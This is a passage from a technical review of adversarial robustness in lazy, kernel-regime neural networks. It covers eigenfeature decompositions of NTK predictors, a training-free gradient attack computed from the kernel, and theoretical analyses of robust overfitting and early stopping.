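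None of these theorems addresses robust accuracy on new inputs. Gao and colleagues note that in practice, extra capacity lowers the training loss but does much less for robustness on test data. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied lazy networks that learn a smooth function from noisy samples by ordinary training, and measured the expected squared error at new inputs under attack. This error falls at the best possible rate with more data if training stops early, but diverges if the networks fit the noisy samples exactly. The networks were not trained on perturbed inputs, so the result does not contradict the convergence theorems, but it shows that a lazy network can fit its training data perfectly and still have very poor robustness elsewhere. Hou and colleagues also cite a proof by Fu and Wang (2025) that adversarial training itself makes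 such networks less robust if it continues for too long.

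## Splitting a kernel predictor into robust and non-robust directions

A lazy network trained on clean data until it fits them exactly becomes a kernel predictor with a known formula. Such predictors are often easy to fool, and the formula can be used to split one into parts and find those that an attack exploits. Tsilivis and Kempe did this for the kernels of several standard architectures. They wrote each predictor as a sum of functions, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and measured each function's accuracy with and without an attack. The functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to stay accurate under attack, while many of the others predicted labels well only on clean data.

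These predictors come from ordinary training, but the results also matter for adversarial training, which uses the same kernel in the lazy regime.

### One function per eigenvector

For $n$ training inputs $X$ with labels $Y$, the formula is

$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}Y .$$

The kernel matrix $K(X,X)$ holds the kernel similarity of every pair of training inputs. It is symmetric, so it has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every training example, so one can think of it as a pattern across the training set. The inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$, and substituting this into the formula gives

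$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{v_i\cdot Y}{\lambda_i}\,K(x,X)\,v_i .$$

The function $f^{(i)}$ is a kernel eigenfeature. Its factor $v_i\cdot Y$ measures how much of the labels $Y$ lies along $v_i$, and $K(x,X)\,v_i$ extends $v_i$ from the training inputs to every other input. At training input $x_j$, the eigenvalue cancels and the eigenfeature equals $(v_i\cdot Y)$ times the $j$-th entry of $v_i$. Summing these values over all the eigenvectors recovers the labels exactly.

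### A two-coordinate example

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label $y$ 90% of the time. The second, $x_2$, equals $0.1\,y$. An attacker may shift each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. A classifier that puts all its weight on $x_1$ is 90% accurate, and the attacker needs a shift of 1 to flip its answer. One that puts all its weight on $x_2$ is always right on clean data, but a shift of 0.1 flips its answer.

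The linear kernel $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$ gives predictors of the form $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Fitting every label exactly requires $w_1+0.1\,w_2=1$ for the examples where $x_1$ agrees with the label and $-w_1+0.1\,w_2=1$ for the others. The only solution is $w=(0,10)$. The resulting predictor, $10\,x_2$, does not depend on the robust coordinate $x_1$, and its sign flips at a perturbation of size 0.1.

The 10% of examples where $x_1$ disagrees with the label cause the problem. If $x_1$ always agreed with the label, the smallest weights that fit the data would be about $(0.99,\,0.10)$, and flipping the prediction would take a shift of about 0.92.

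Now split the predictor. The data have only two dimensions, so the kernel matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, and the sum runs over those two. Their eigenfeatures are

$$f^{(1)}(x)\approx0.80\,x_1+0.06\,x_2,\qquad f^{(2)}(x)\approx-0.80\,x_1+9.94\,x_2 ,$$

which add up to $10\,x_2$.

| Function | Eigenvalue divided by $n$ | Clean accuracy | Shift at which accuracy collapses | Accuracy after the collapse |
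|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f^{(1)}$ | 1.006 | 90% | 0.93 | 0% |
| $f^{(2)}$ | 0.0036 | 100% | 0.018 | 10% |
| $f^{(1)}+f^{(2)}=10\,x_2$ | | 100% | 0.1 | 0% |

The eigenfeature with the large eigenvalue is nearly the robust coordinate. The other is perfectly accurate on clean data but extremely fragile, even more so than the full predictor, because it also cancels the contribution of $x_1$ from the first eigenfeature. So the robustness of a sum can differ a lot from the robustness of its parts, which matters later when building a robust classifier by choosing among eigenfeatures.

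### Why a large eigenvalue favours robustness

The RKHS norm, which measures how much weight change a function requires, explains much of the pattern. The norm of $f^{(i)}$ is $|v_i\cdot Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and the squares of these norms add up to $Y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, the squared norm of the whole predictor. In the example, this squared norm is 100, of which the fragile eigenfeature contributes 99.4 and the robust one 0.6.

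On the training set, the typical (root-mean-square) output of $f^{(i)}$ is $|v_i\cdot Y|/\sqrt n$. To flip its answer, an attacker has to bring an output of that size down to zero. As before, the output can change by at most the norm times the kernel distance $\sqrt{K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')}$ between the two inputs. The factor $|v_i\cdot Y|$ cancels, and flipping a typical output takes a kernel distance of at least

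$$\sqrt{\lambda_i/n}.$$

For the linear kernel, kernel distance is ordinary distance, and the two values in the example are 1.0 and 0.06.

This argument guarantees some robustness for directions with large eigenvalues, but it doesn't prove that directions with small eigenvalues are fragile, because the bound may be loose. The bound also uses distance in the kernel's feature space rather than in pixels. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) report a proof that NTK features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust, which Tsilivis and Kempe had observed only in experiments.

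Singh and colleagues also consider any predictor of the form $\beta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed feature map and $\beta$ holds the output weights. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the data, with eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. If one keeps only some of these directions, a projection matrix $M$ replaces $\phi(x)$ by $M\phi(x)$. For an attack of Euclidean radius $\Delta$, they prove that the correlation with the target under attack is at least

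$$\beta^\top\Sigma M\beta-L\,\Delta\,\|\beta\|\sqrt{\sigma^2+\beta^\top\Sigma\beta},$$

where $L$ limits how fast $\phi$ can change and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the targets. They therefore rank directions by $\lambda_i(\beta\cdot u_i)^2$, the contribution of each one to the first term. This score rewards a large eigenvalue only if the predictor also uses that direction. That is sensible, because a direction in which the inputs vary a great deal may have nothing to do with the label.

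However, the bound's second term is the same whichever directions one keeps, so the ranking depends only on the first term, the correlation on clean data. In the two-coordinate example, the scores are 0.645 and 0.355, and the bound subtracts $10\Delta$ from each. The actual loss is about $0.8\Delta$ for the first direction and $10\Delta$ for the second. The more robust direction has the higher score here, but the bound leaves out most of the difference in robustness between the two.

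### Which eigenfeatures of image kernels are robust

Tsilivis and Kempe computed eigenfeatures for the kernels of fully connected networks of five depths and convolutional networks of two depths. Their comparison across architectures used 10,000 MNIST images with all ten digits, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them cars and half airplanes. They scored each eigenfeature as a classifier in its own right. For two classes, the scores are

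$$\text{usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb 1\{\mathrm{sgn}\,f^{(i)}(x)=y\}\big],\qquad \text{robustness}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x'\in\mathcal B(x)}\mathbb 1\{\mathrm{sgn}\,f^{(i)}(x')=y\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Usefulness is thus clean accuracy, which they measured on held-out images. They estimated robustness by running FGSM against the eigenfeature alone, with the usual $\varepsilon$ for each dataset.

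An eigenfeature counts as useful if its accuracy is better than chance, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes and 0.1 for ten. It counts as robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero. This standard is lenient because a classifier that always predicts "car" on the two-class task has a robust accuracy of 0.5. FGSM is also a fairly weak attack, so the measured robustness may be too high.

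For cars and airplanes, the first 100 eigenfeatures have clean accuracies of up to roughly 0.8 and accuracies under attack ranging from 0 to roughly 0.6. The robust features tend to have the largest eigenvalues. Many of the others are useful but non-robust, with clean accuracy well above chance and almost no accuracy under attack. The pattern changes little across architectures on the same dataset.

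The MNIST scores are much lower, and Tsilivis and Kempe plot both on a scale that ends at 0.3. The scores are low because each eigenfeature can predict only two of the ten digits, which limits its accuracy to about 0.2, not because digits are harder. With ten classes, $Y$ has one column per class, so $v_i\cdot Y$ is a fixed list of ten numbers that $f^{(i)}$ multiplies by a single number depending on the input. If that number is positive, the predicted class is the one with the largest entry in the list, and if it is negative, the one with the smallest. On MNIST too, the robust eigenfeatures are mostly those with the largest eigenvalues.

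These plots cover 100 of the 10,000 eigenfeatures, all from the top of the spectrum. They support the claim that robustness falls quickly within that group, but provide little evidence about the remaining 99%, from which Tsilivis and Kempe show only individual examples.

Tsilivis and Kempe plotted each eigenfeature's gradient with respect to the pixels as an image, to see what the eigenfeature responds to. Bright spots mark pixels where a small change would strongly alter the output. For a photograph of a car, the first five eigenfeatures looked much the same across all seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent the picture's dominant colour, and the fifth to respond to horizontal edges. Dominant colour is a plausible clue for this task because many photographs of airplanes are mostly sky.

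The useful but non-robust eigenfeatures look like random noise, yet several that Cagnetta and colleagues reproduce predict the class very accurately. The researchers themselves judged which images show edges and which show noise, and they didn't test these judgements on other viewers. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier inferred from their relabelled images that useful non-robust features must exist. Cagnetta and colleagues give such features as explicit functions that anyone can compute and inspect.

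### An attack that needs no trained network

The formula for the predictor also gives a formula for fooling it. To treat the kernel's output as a classifier's, Tsilivis and Kempe convert it into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ and use the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is $(p-1)\nabla_xf(x)$ if the label is $+1$ and $p\,\nabla_xf(x)$ if it is $-1$. Since $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor in front always has the opposite sign to the label. The one-step attack is therefore

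$$\tilde x=x-\varepsilon\,y\;\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_xf(x)\big),\qquad \nabla_xf(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n\alpha_j\,\nabla_xK(x,x_j),\qquad \alpha=K(X,X)^{-1}Y .$$

Because the architecture determines $K$ and the training data determine $\alpha$, an attacker who knows both can compute the perturbation before anyone trains the network. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient is $(0,10)$, so the attack moves $x_2$ by $\varepsilon$ against the label. Every linear model that fits those data exactly has the same weights, so the same perturbation works against all of them.

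The gradient also gives a rough estimate of how large a perturbation must be. At a training input, the output equals the label, and to first order the attack reduces its magnitude by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. The answer flips once this product exceeds 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (three colours at each of $32\times32$ positions). With $\varepsilon=8/255$, an average absolute gradient entry of 0.0104 is enough, because the attack adds up thousands of small effects.

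The gradient of $f$ is the sum of the gradients of its eigenfeatures, so one can trace the direction of an attack back to individual eigenvectors. The final perturbation is harder to decompose this way, because FGSM keeps only the sign of the summed gradient at each pixel.

Most attacks on a network whose weights are secret either query it repeatedly or train a substitute network and attack that. This attack does neither, so Tsilivis and Kempe call it training-free. The name is fair but slightly overstated. The attacker needs the actual training set and has to solve a linear system with one unknown per training example, which gives the same predictor as training an infinitely wide network to convergence. For the 50,000 MNIST training images that Tsilivis and Kempe use, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

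The formula describes an infinitely wide network, so Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether the attack transfers to finite ones. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units on MNIST and on the car and airplane images, three times per dataset from different random weights. They used clean images, squared loss and 100,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent, with a small learning rate that should keep the networks close to the lazy regime. However, the hidden weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01 rather than 1, which makes a given shift larger relative to the starting weights. These networks were therefore probably less lazy than equally wide ones with standard starting weights.

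At various points during training, they compared each network's loss gradient with the kernel predictor's at a matching time. They matched the two time scales by hand at pass 1,000 and assumed the scales were proportional after that. Before convergence, the kernel predictor's formula multiplies each eigenfeature by a factor that approaches 1 sooner for larger eigenvalues.

Tsilivis and Kempe measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On the CIFAR-10 task, they found values between roughly 0.86 and 0.96. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. So the kernel predicts most of the direction in which each network is vulnerable, without access to the network's weights.

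The kernel's perturbations also reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as FGSM perturbations computed from the networks' own weights. By the end of training, both attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on the CIFAR-10 task, and results on MNIST were similar. This comparison is less informative than the cosine similarity because networks trained on clean images are so fragile that many different perturbations would defeat them, and accuracy can't show which of two attacks is stronger once both reach 0%.

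Networks with different random starting weights had very similar loss gradients, all close to the kernel's. This gives a simple explanation for why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. In the lazy regime, two networks with the same architecture and training data approximate the same kernel predictor, so they share its weaknesses. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest this explanation may extend to fully connected networks of different depths, because the kernel of a deeper network is a fairly simple function of the kernel of a shallower one. They did not test this, and they say the attack itself needs study on more architectures, kernels and datasets.

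The attack does not apply directly to adversarially trained networks, even lazy ones. Their inputs change during training, so an attacker cannot compute $\alpha$ in advance by solving one linear system.

### What choosing among eigenfeatures cannot do

If the robust eigenfeatures lie at the top of the spectrum, it is natural to try keeping only those. This works well in the two-coordinate example, where the first eigenfeature alone is 90% accurate and keeps that accuracy against every attack with $\varepsilon$ below 0.93.

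Tsilivis and Kempe tried the same thing on images. They ranked the eigenfeatures by measured robustness, built predictors from the $r$ most robust ones, and attacked each predictor with FGSM and ten-step PGD. They tested $r$ up to 30 on MNIST and up to 15 or 30 on CIFAR-10, depending on the kernel. For cars and airplanes, the reduced predictors gained some robustness, with the most at an intermediate $r$. On ten-digit MNIST, no choice of $r$ gave reasonable accuracy without losing robustness. They conclude that the robust features of standard models are unlikely to be enough for robustness, and that training needs something like adversarial examples.

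The MNIST failure is less surprising given that each eigenfeature can predict only two digits. A ten-digit classifier has to combine several of them, and an attack on the combination can exploit inputs where their contributions nearly cancel. The robustness ranking doesn't account for this, because it tests each eigenfeature separately.

The experiment does not show that a fixed kernel is incapable of robust classification, because selecting eigenfeatures is much more restrictive than adversarial training in the lazy regime. Selection either drops an eigenfeature or keeps it with the coefficient fitted to the clean labels, while adversarial training can change the coefficients. Adversarial training also evaluates the kernel at perturbed inputs $\tilde x$, which adds functions $K(\cdot,\tilde x)$ that may lie outside the span of the original eigenfeatures. If the kernel is universal, its RKHS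 contains a function that separates the perturbation sets, as the convergence theory requires, even when every selection of eigenfeatures fails.

But both methods use features that the architecture, the random initialization and the training inputs have already fixed. The labels affect only the coefficients $v_i\cdot Y$, not the eigenvectors, and the perturbation set doesn't affect the decomposition at all. The eigenvectors correspond to different ways the training inputs vary, ordered by how much variation the kernel measures, so whether a robust predictor of the label is among those with the largest eigenvalues is partly luck. In the two-coordinate example, the first eigenvector corresponded to the robust coordinate because that coordinate also had by far the larger variance.

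A kernel may have no robust direction. Suppose the two coordinates in the example are instead independent random signs, and the label is their product, $y=x_1x_2$. The product predicts the label perfectly, and an attacker has to shift a coordinate by 1 to flip it. But every linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has zero correlation with the label and classifies no better than guessing, so the linear kernel contains no feature that adversarial training could give more weight to. Robust classification then requires another kernel, or hidden weights that change until the network computes the product.

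The kernel of a wide ReLU network is much richer than the linear one, so a robust direction may be present but have a tiny eigenvalue. Reweighting can then amplify it, but a smaller eigenvalue means a larger norm. An eigenfeature whose typical output has size 1 has a norm of $\sqrt{n/\lambda_i}$, which is 1.0 and 16.7 for the two eigenfeatures of the original example. Since a larger norm requires a wider network, a direction with a small enough eigenvalue may be unusable in practice.

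Selection has given better results when the features come from a trained network. Singh and colleagues apply their ranking to the last hidden layer of ordinary image classifiers. They compute the matrix $\Sigma$ from that layer's outputs on the training images, take the highest-scoring directions for each class, and project the output weights onto them. This requires no further training, and the network runs as fast as before. They report consistent gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, including for adversarially trained networks. Their method only removes directions, so training must already have put robust ones in that layer. A finite network can add robust directions when its kernel changes during training, which does not happen in a lazy network. Tsilivis and Kempe observed such changes under adversarial training.

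## How long training affects robustness in the kernel regime

An adversarially trained network is often most robust partway through training. After that, its loss on perturbed training inputs keeps falling while its accuracy on perturbed test inputs gets worse. Rice and co-authors reported this in 2020, and researchers now call it robust overfitting. The convergence theorems concern only the training loss, so they can't predict it, but other analyses in the kernel regime do. Their results differ on what function long training leads to, but all of them imply that stopping early helps.

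### A formula for adversarial training over time

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derived a formula for the predictor at any time during adversarial training with squared loss. To do this, they had to simplify the attack by removing the boundary of the perturbation set, which is awkward to handle in continuous time. Their attack starts at the clean input $x_i$ and follows the loss gradient uphill for a search time $S$, and a search rate $\eta_i(t)$ controls how far it moves.

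They then replace the network's input gradient during the search by its value at the clean input before training. Let $g_i$ be the squared length of that gradient. The error now grows exponentially during the search, so the perturbed input $\tilde x_i$ satisfies

$$f(W_t,\tilde x_i)-y_i=c_i(t)\,\big(f(W_t,x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad c_i(t)=e^{g_i\,\eta_i(t)\,S}.$$

Suppose the label is 1, the clean output is 0.2 and $g_i\eta_iS=0.5$. The attack multiplies the error of $-0.8$ by 1.65, so the output falls to $-0.32$, which has the wrong sign.

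A further simplification concerns the weight update, which evaluates the kernel at the clean inputs instead of the perturbed ones. The errors on the training set then follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(f_t(X)-Y\big)=-K(X,X)\,C(t)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big),$$

where $C(t)$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $c_i(t)$. Ordinary training obeys the same equation with every $c_i$ equal to 1. In this model, then, adversarial training is ordinary training in which each example has its own speed. The solution is

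$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad \Xi(t)=\int_0^t C(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The matrix $\Xi(t)$ contains all the information about the perturbations. Its $i$-th diagonal entry is the effective training time of example $i$, which equals $t$ in ordinary training.

Fu and Wang prove that the simplified model matches a real fully connected network with smooth activations, over any fixed training time, as the layers become infinitely wide. The theorem also takes the input dimension to infinity, which probably explains why such drastic simplifications introduce no error in the limit. As the dimension grows, a perturbation of fixed length becomes vanishingly small relative to the input, so it hardly affects the kernel, though it can still change the output. It is much less clear whether the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are enough for the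 simplifications to hold.

### Why long training leads back to the ordinary network

As training continues, the entries of $\Xi(t)$ grow without limit, the matrix exponential vanishes, and the formula becomes

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Ordinary training ends at exactly the same function. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting. On this account, early stopping helps because it ends training while $\Xi(t)$ still affects the predictor.

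One step in the derivation merges a product of matrix exponentials into a single exponential, which is valid if the attack strength stays constant but not in general. The limit still holds without this step. If $e$ is the vector of training errors, the quantity $e^\top K(X,X)^{-1}e$ falls at the rate $2\,e^\top C(t)\,e$, which is at least $2\|e\|^2$ because every $c_i$ is at least 1. The errors therefore shrink to zero whatever the attack strengths are. Every weight update is a combination of the weight gradients at the clean inputs, and only one function reachable through such updates fits all the labels.

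The degeneration occurs because the attack follows the gradient of the loss. With squared loss, this gradient is zero once the clean output equals the label, so the search never leaves $x_i$. An attack with a fixed radius and a random starting point, such as the usual form of PGD, would still find nearby points with higher loss. Training a real network on these points could make the function flatter around $x_i$. This cannot happen in the simplified model, because it fixes the input gradient at its value before training. With the antisymmetric initialization, that value is zero, so the model's attack has no effect.

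The formula also doesn't show that the network is more robust before the limit than at the limit. If every example has the same factor $c_i$, adversarial training follows the same path as ordinary training, only faster. Any robustness beyond that of an ordinarily trained network stopped early has to come from differences in $c_i$ between examples.

### A separate training time for each example

Fu and Wang's algorithm, Adv-NTK, learns these training times directly by treating the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ as parameters, with one for each training example and class. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they built the kernel predictor from 10,000 images, which gives 100,000 parameters, and tuned it on another 2,000. All the parameters start at zero, so the predictor initially outputs zero everywhere. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of the tuning images, attacks the current predictor on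 them with PGD, and adjusts the training times to reduce the squared loss on the perturbed images.

They compared Adv-NTK with the infinite-width predictor from ordinary training and with adversarially trained finite networks. Both baselines used all 12,000 images. The accuracies below are on test images under PGD with $\varepsilon=8/255$, averaged over three runs.

| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
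|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.1% | 1.7% | 23.5% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

Adv-NTK clearly improves on ordinary training with the same kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe found no robust ten-digit classifier by keeping or dropping eigenfeatures, but adjusting the coefficients continuously gets more robustness from fixed features, at least on this task, although an accuracy in the twenties is still poor.

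Adv-NTK compares less favourably with finite networks than the table suggests. The deepest finite networks do no better than guessing, so beating them is weak evidence for Adv-NTK. The table also reports finite networks at the end of training, whereas Adv-NTK uses its tuning images to avoid overfitting. When Fu and Wang tracked the five-layer networks during training, Adv-NTK did not beat the best checkpoint. They suspect that the nonlinearity of finite networks adds robustness that the kernel model lacks.

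The finite networks also only partly support the degeneration account. The three-layer fully connected network ended at 26.9%, far above the 2.8% of the predictor it should approach. Much longer training might close that gap, but the theorem covers only a fixed time interval as the width grows, so it can't guarantee this for any particular network.

### A kernel predictor that becomes flat at its training points

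Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, keep the fixed attack radius and arrive at a different endpoint. They look for the function in an RKHS that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\delta)\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on the RKHS norm. For a small attack, $f$ is nearly linear around each training input, and the largest squared error there is about

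$$\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\big)^2 .$$

Even a function that fits every label has a loss of $\varepsilon^2\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2$ at example $i$. The attack therefore penalizes the slope at the training inputs, and this penalty competes with the penalty on the norm.

Zhang and Li work out the result as $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ both go to zero. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$, the norm penalty dominates, and the solution approaches ordinary interpolation, the smallest-norm function that fits the clean labels. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$, the slope penalty dominates, and the solution fits the labels and is flat at every training input.

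A function that is flat at its training inputs has to be steeper between them. If two nearby inputs have different labels and the true function is a straight line between them, a cubic that matches both labels and is flat at both ends is steepest halfway, where its slope is 1.5 times that of the line. For this two-point setting, Zhang and Li prove that the solution with too small a $\lambda$ has a larger error and a larger maximum slope than ordinary interpolation. With $\lambda$ of order $\varepsilon^2$, adversarial training does better than ordinary interpolation on both measures. They prove a similar result for a quadratic kernel with perpendicular inputs. For general kernels, they prove only that too small a $\lambda$ makes the function steeper.

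Fu and Wang predict that long adversarial training ends at the ordinary network, but Zhang and Li predict a worse outcome. The predictions differ because only Zhang and Li let training change the function's slope at the training inputs. Their setting is probably the better guide to a lazy network in a fixed input dimension, because that network's weight updates evaluate the kernel at perturbed inputs. They also conjecture that as $\lambda$ shrinks further, the higher derivatives at the training inputs vanish too, and the norm keeps growing. This agrees with the convergence theory, where robust fitting also needs a larger norm.

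Early stopping can replace the norm penalty, because gradient descent starts from a small function and needs time to build up a large norm. When Zhang and Li ran adversarial training on 50 synthetic examples without a penalty, both the test error and the maximum slope eventually got worse.

Zhang and Li's results on real images are weaker. They trained on pairs of MNIST digits with 100 images per pair, using 40 randomly perturbed copies of each image instead of attacked ones. For 2 against 7, ordinary regression had a test error of 0.215. Training on the perturbed copies gave 0.162 at the smallest $\lambda$ and 0.160 at the best one, so the model hardly overfit, and even the smallest $\lambda$ beat ordinary regression. They suspect numerical problems caused this. They also measure robustness only by the maximum slope, which limits how much an attack can change the output but doesn't give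 the accuracy under attack.

### Early stopping without adversarial training

If early stopping is a source of robustness in its own right, it should also help networks that train on clean data. The early-stopping result of Hou and colleagues confirms this for smooth targets. The labels are $Y=f^*(X)+\xi$, with inputs spread over the cube $[0,1]^d$ and random noise $\xi$. They measure the adversarial risk of a predictor $\hat f$,

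$$R_A=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big],$$

where the attacker may move a test input by up to $r$ within the cube. The true function belongs to a Sobolev space of smoothness $s$. When $s$ is a whole number, this means that its derivatives up to order $s$ exist, in a generalized sense, and have finite mean square. Up to constants, the lowest risk that any method can guarantee for all such functions of bounded norm is

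$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The first term is the error caused by the attack, which remains even if the estimate equals $f^*$ exactly. Moving the input by $r$ changes a function with bounded slope by an amount of order $r$, so the squared error is of order $r^2$. The second term is the usual error of estimating a function from $n$ noisy samples.

For example, take $n=10{,}000$, $d=10$, $s=5.5$ and $r=0.05$, with all constants set to 1. The attack term is $0.05^2=0.0025$, and the sampling term is $10{,}000^{-11/21}\approx0.0080$. The sampling term dominates, and reducing it to the size of the attack term would take about 93,000 samples. The two terms are equal at $r\approx0.09$. At $r=0.2$, the attack term is 0.04, and more data would hardly help.

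Hou and colleagues show that a wide ReLU network reaches this optimal rate if $s>d/2$ and training stops at time $t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$, which is about 125 in the example. Their proof splits the error under attack into two parts:

$$\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\le2\big|\hat f(X)-f^*(X)\big|^2+2\big|\hat f(x')-\hat f(X)\big|^2 .$$

The first part is the ordinary error, which earlier work showed is made as small as possible by early stopping. The second part measures how much the predictor changes within the attack radius. Averaged over inputs, the largest such change is at most of order $r^2$ times the squared norm of $\hat f$. The last step is to show that this norm stays bounded up to time $t^*$, which works because the RKHS of the network's kernel is a Sobolev space with smoothness $(d+1)/2$.

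By time $t$, training has fitted only a fraction $1-e^{-t\lambda_i/n}$ of the eigenfeature with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Stopping early therefore keeps the norm bounded, because it mostly leaves out the eigenfeatures with small eigenvalues, which need the largest norm to fit. In the two-coordinate example, the predictor at $t=10$ is 90% accurate and stays that accurate until the attacker can shift each coordinate by about 0.69, compared with 0.1 after full training.

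The stopping time $t^*$ depends on the smoothness $s$, which is usually unknown, so in practice one would use held-out data to choose when to stop.

### How fitting noisy labels exposes a network to attack

Hou and colleagues prove that if a network trains until it fits every noisy label, the noise is Gaussian, and $nr^d$ goes to infinity, then the adversarial risk grows at least like $\log(nr^d)$. The quantity $nr^d$ is roughly the number of training inputs within the attack radius of a test point. The network fits the noisy label at each of these inputs, so the attacker only has to move the test input to the one with the most extreme noise. The largest of $k$ Gaussian draws grows like $\sqrt{\log k}$, so its square grows like $\log k$.

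This argument applies to any predictor that fits the labels exactly, whatever its kernel. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over a unit square and $r=0.05$, about 79 inputs lie within $r$ of a typical test point. If the label noise has standard deviation 0.3, the largest noise value among them is typically about 0.7. The attacker can therefore cause an error of that size even if the true function is constant.

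A predictor can be very accurate on average and still have this weakness. Hou and colleagues demonstrate this with a kernel from earlier work that adds a narrow spike to the NTK. The spikes are of order $n^{-3/d}$ wide, while neighbouring training inputs are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. The predictor fits the noise with spikes so narrow that a random test input almost never lands on one, and the predictor's ordinary error goes to zero. An attacker can look for the spikes, so the adversarial risk still diverges.

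The divergence occurs at finite training times. The lower bound holds for all times beyond $n^{1+6/d}$, which is about 2.5 million for $n=10{,}000$ and $d=10$, compared with the stopping time of 125.

In high dimension, however, the theorem requires a very large number of samples. For example, $nr^d$ reaches 1 only at about $n=10^{13}$ when $d=10$ and $r=0.05$. The bound is therefore uninformative for a dataset like CIFAR-10, and robust overfitting there needs another explanation.

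In experiments with the exact kernel formula, the risk first fell and then rose during training, on synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on medical data with ten variables. The rise was sharp in one dimension but levelled off in the other two cases. Hou and colleagues report the same U-shape without an attack, so part of the rise is ordinary overfitting to noise.

### Why smooth targets are easier than class labels

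The optimal rate shows that fixed features can be as robust as any method, but only for sufficiently smooth targets. The theorem requires $s>d/2$, and every function in such a Sobolev space is continuous. A class label jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at the boundary between classes, so it isn't in the space. If there is a gap between the classes, a smooth function can rise from $-1$ to $+1$ inside it, but its norm grows as the gap narrows, and the constants in the risk bound depend on that norm. Hou and colleagues also assume that inputs occur everywhere in the cube, which rules out a gap.

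Squared error also penalizes mistakes near a decision boundary less than classification error does. If the true value is 0.05 and an attack changes the prediction to $-0.05$, the squared error is 0.01, but the predicted class is wrong.

These results assume a fixed dimension as the number of samples grows, and their hidden constants may depend on the dimension in any way. They are consistent with proofs that lazy networks fail at robust classification when the dimension grows with the data, or when every function that robustly separates the classes has a very large norm.

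## Whether a robust network exists close to random initialization

The convergence theorems for adversarial training are useful only if some network near the starting weights is robust. Gao and colleagues assume that the kernel's function space contains a robust classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that no robust two-layer ReLU network exists near a random initialization, and they suggest that the assumption may be false. The papers' different initializations help reconcile the two results. A randomly initialized network computes a random function that is very fragile. Wang and colleagues leave this function in place, while Gao and colleagues use an antisymmetric initialization that sets it to zero.

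### A theorem about every network near the start

Wang and colleagues study the usual network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, for inputs of length 1. The output signs $a_r$ are random and independent, so the units do not come in pairs. Wang and colleagues define the lazy regime as the set of networks in which each weight vector lies within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its starting value, where $C_0$ does not depend on the width $m$ or the input dimension $d$. The weight matrix then moves by at most $C_0$ in Frobenius norm.

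Fix an input $x$ and a failure probability $p$. Theorem 3.1 states that with probability at least $1-p$ over the random start, one gradient step flips the sign of the output for every network in this set simultaneously. The step is

$$x\;\to\;x+\eta\,\nabla_xf(W,x),\qquad |\eta|=\frac{C_2}{\|\nabla_xf(W,x)\|^2},$$

and its length is of order $1/\sqrt d$. Because the theorem covers the whole set, it does not matter how training chose the weights. Adversarial training can't escape it without moving some unit further than $C_0/\sqrt m$.

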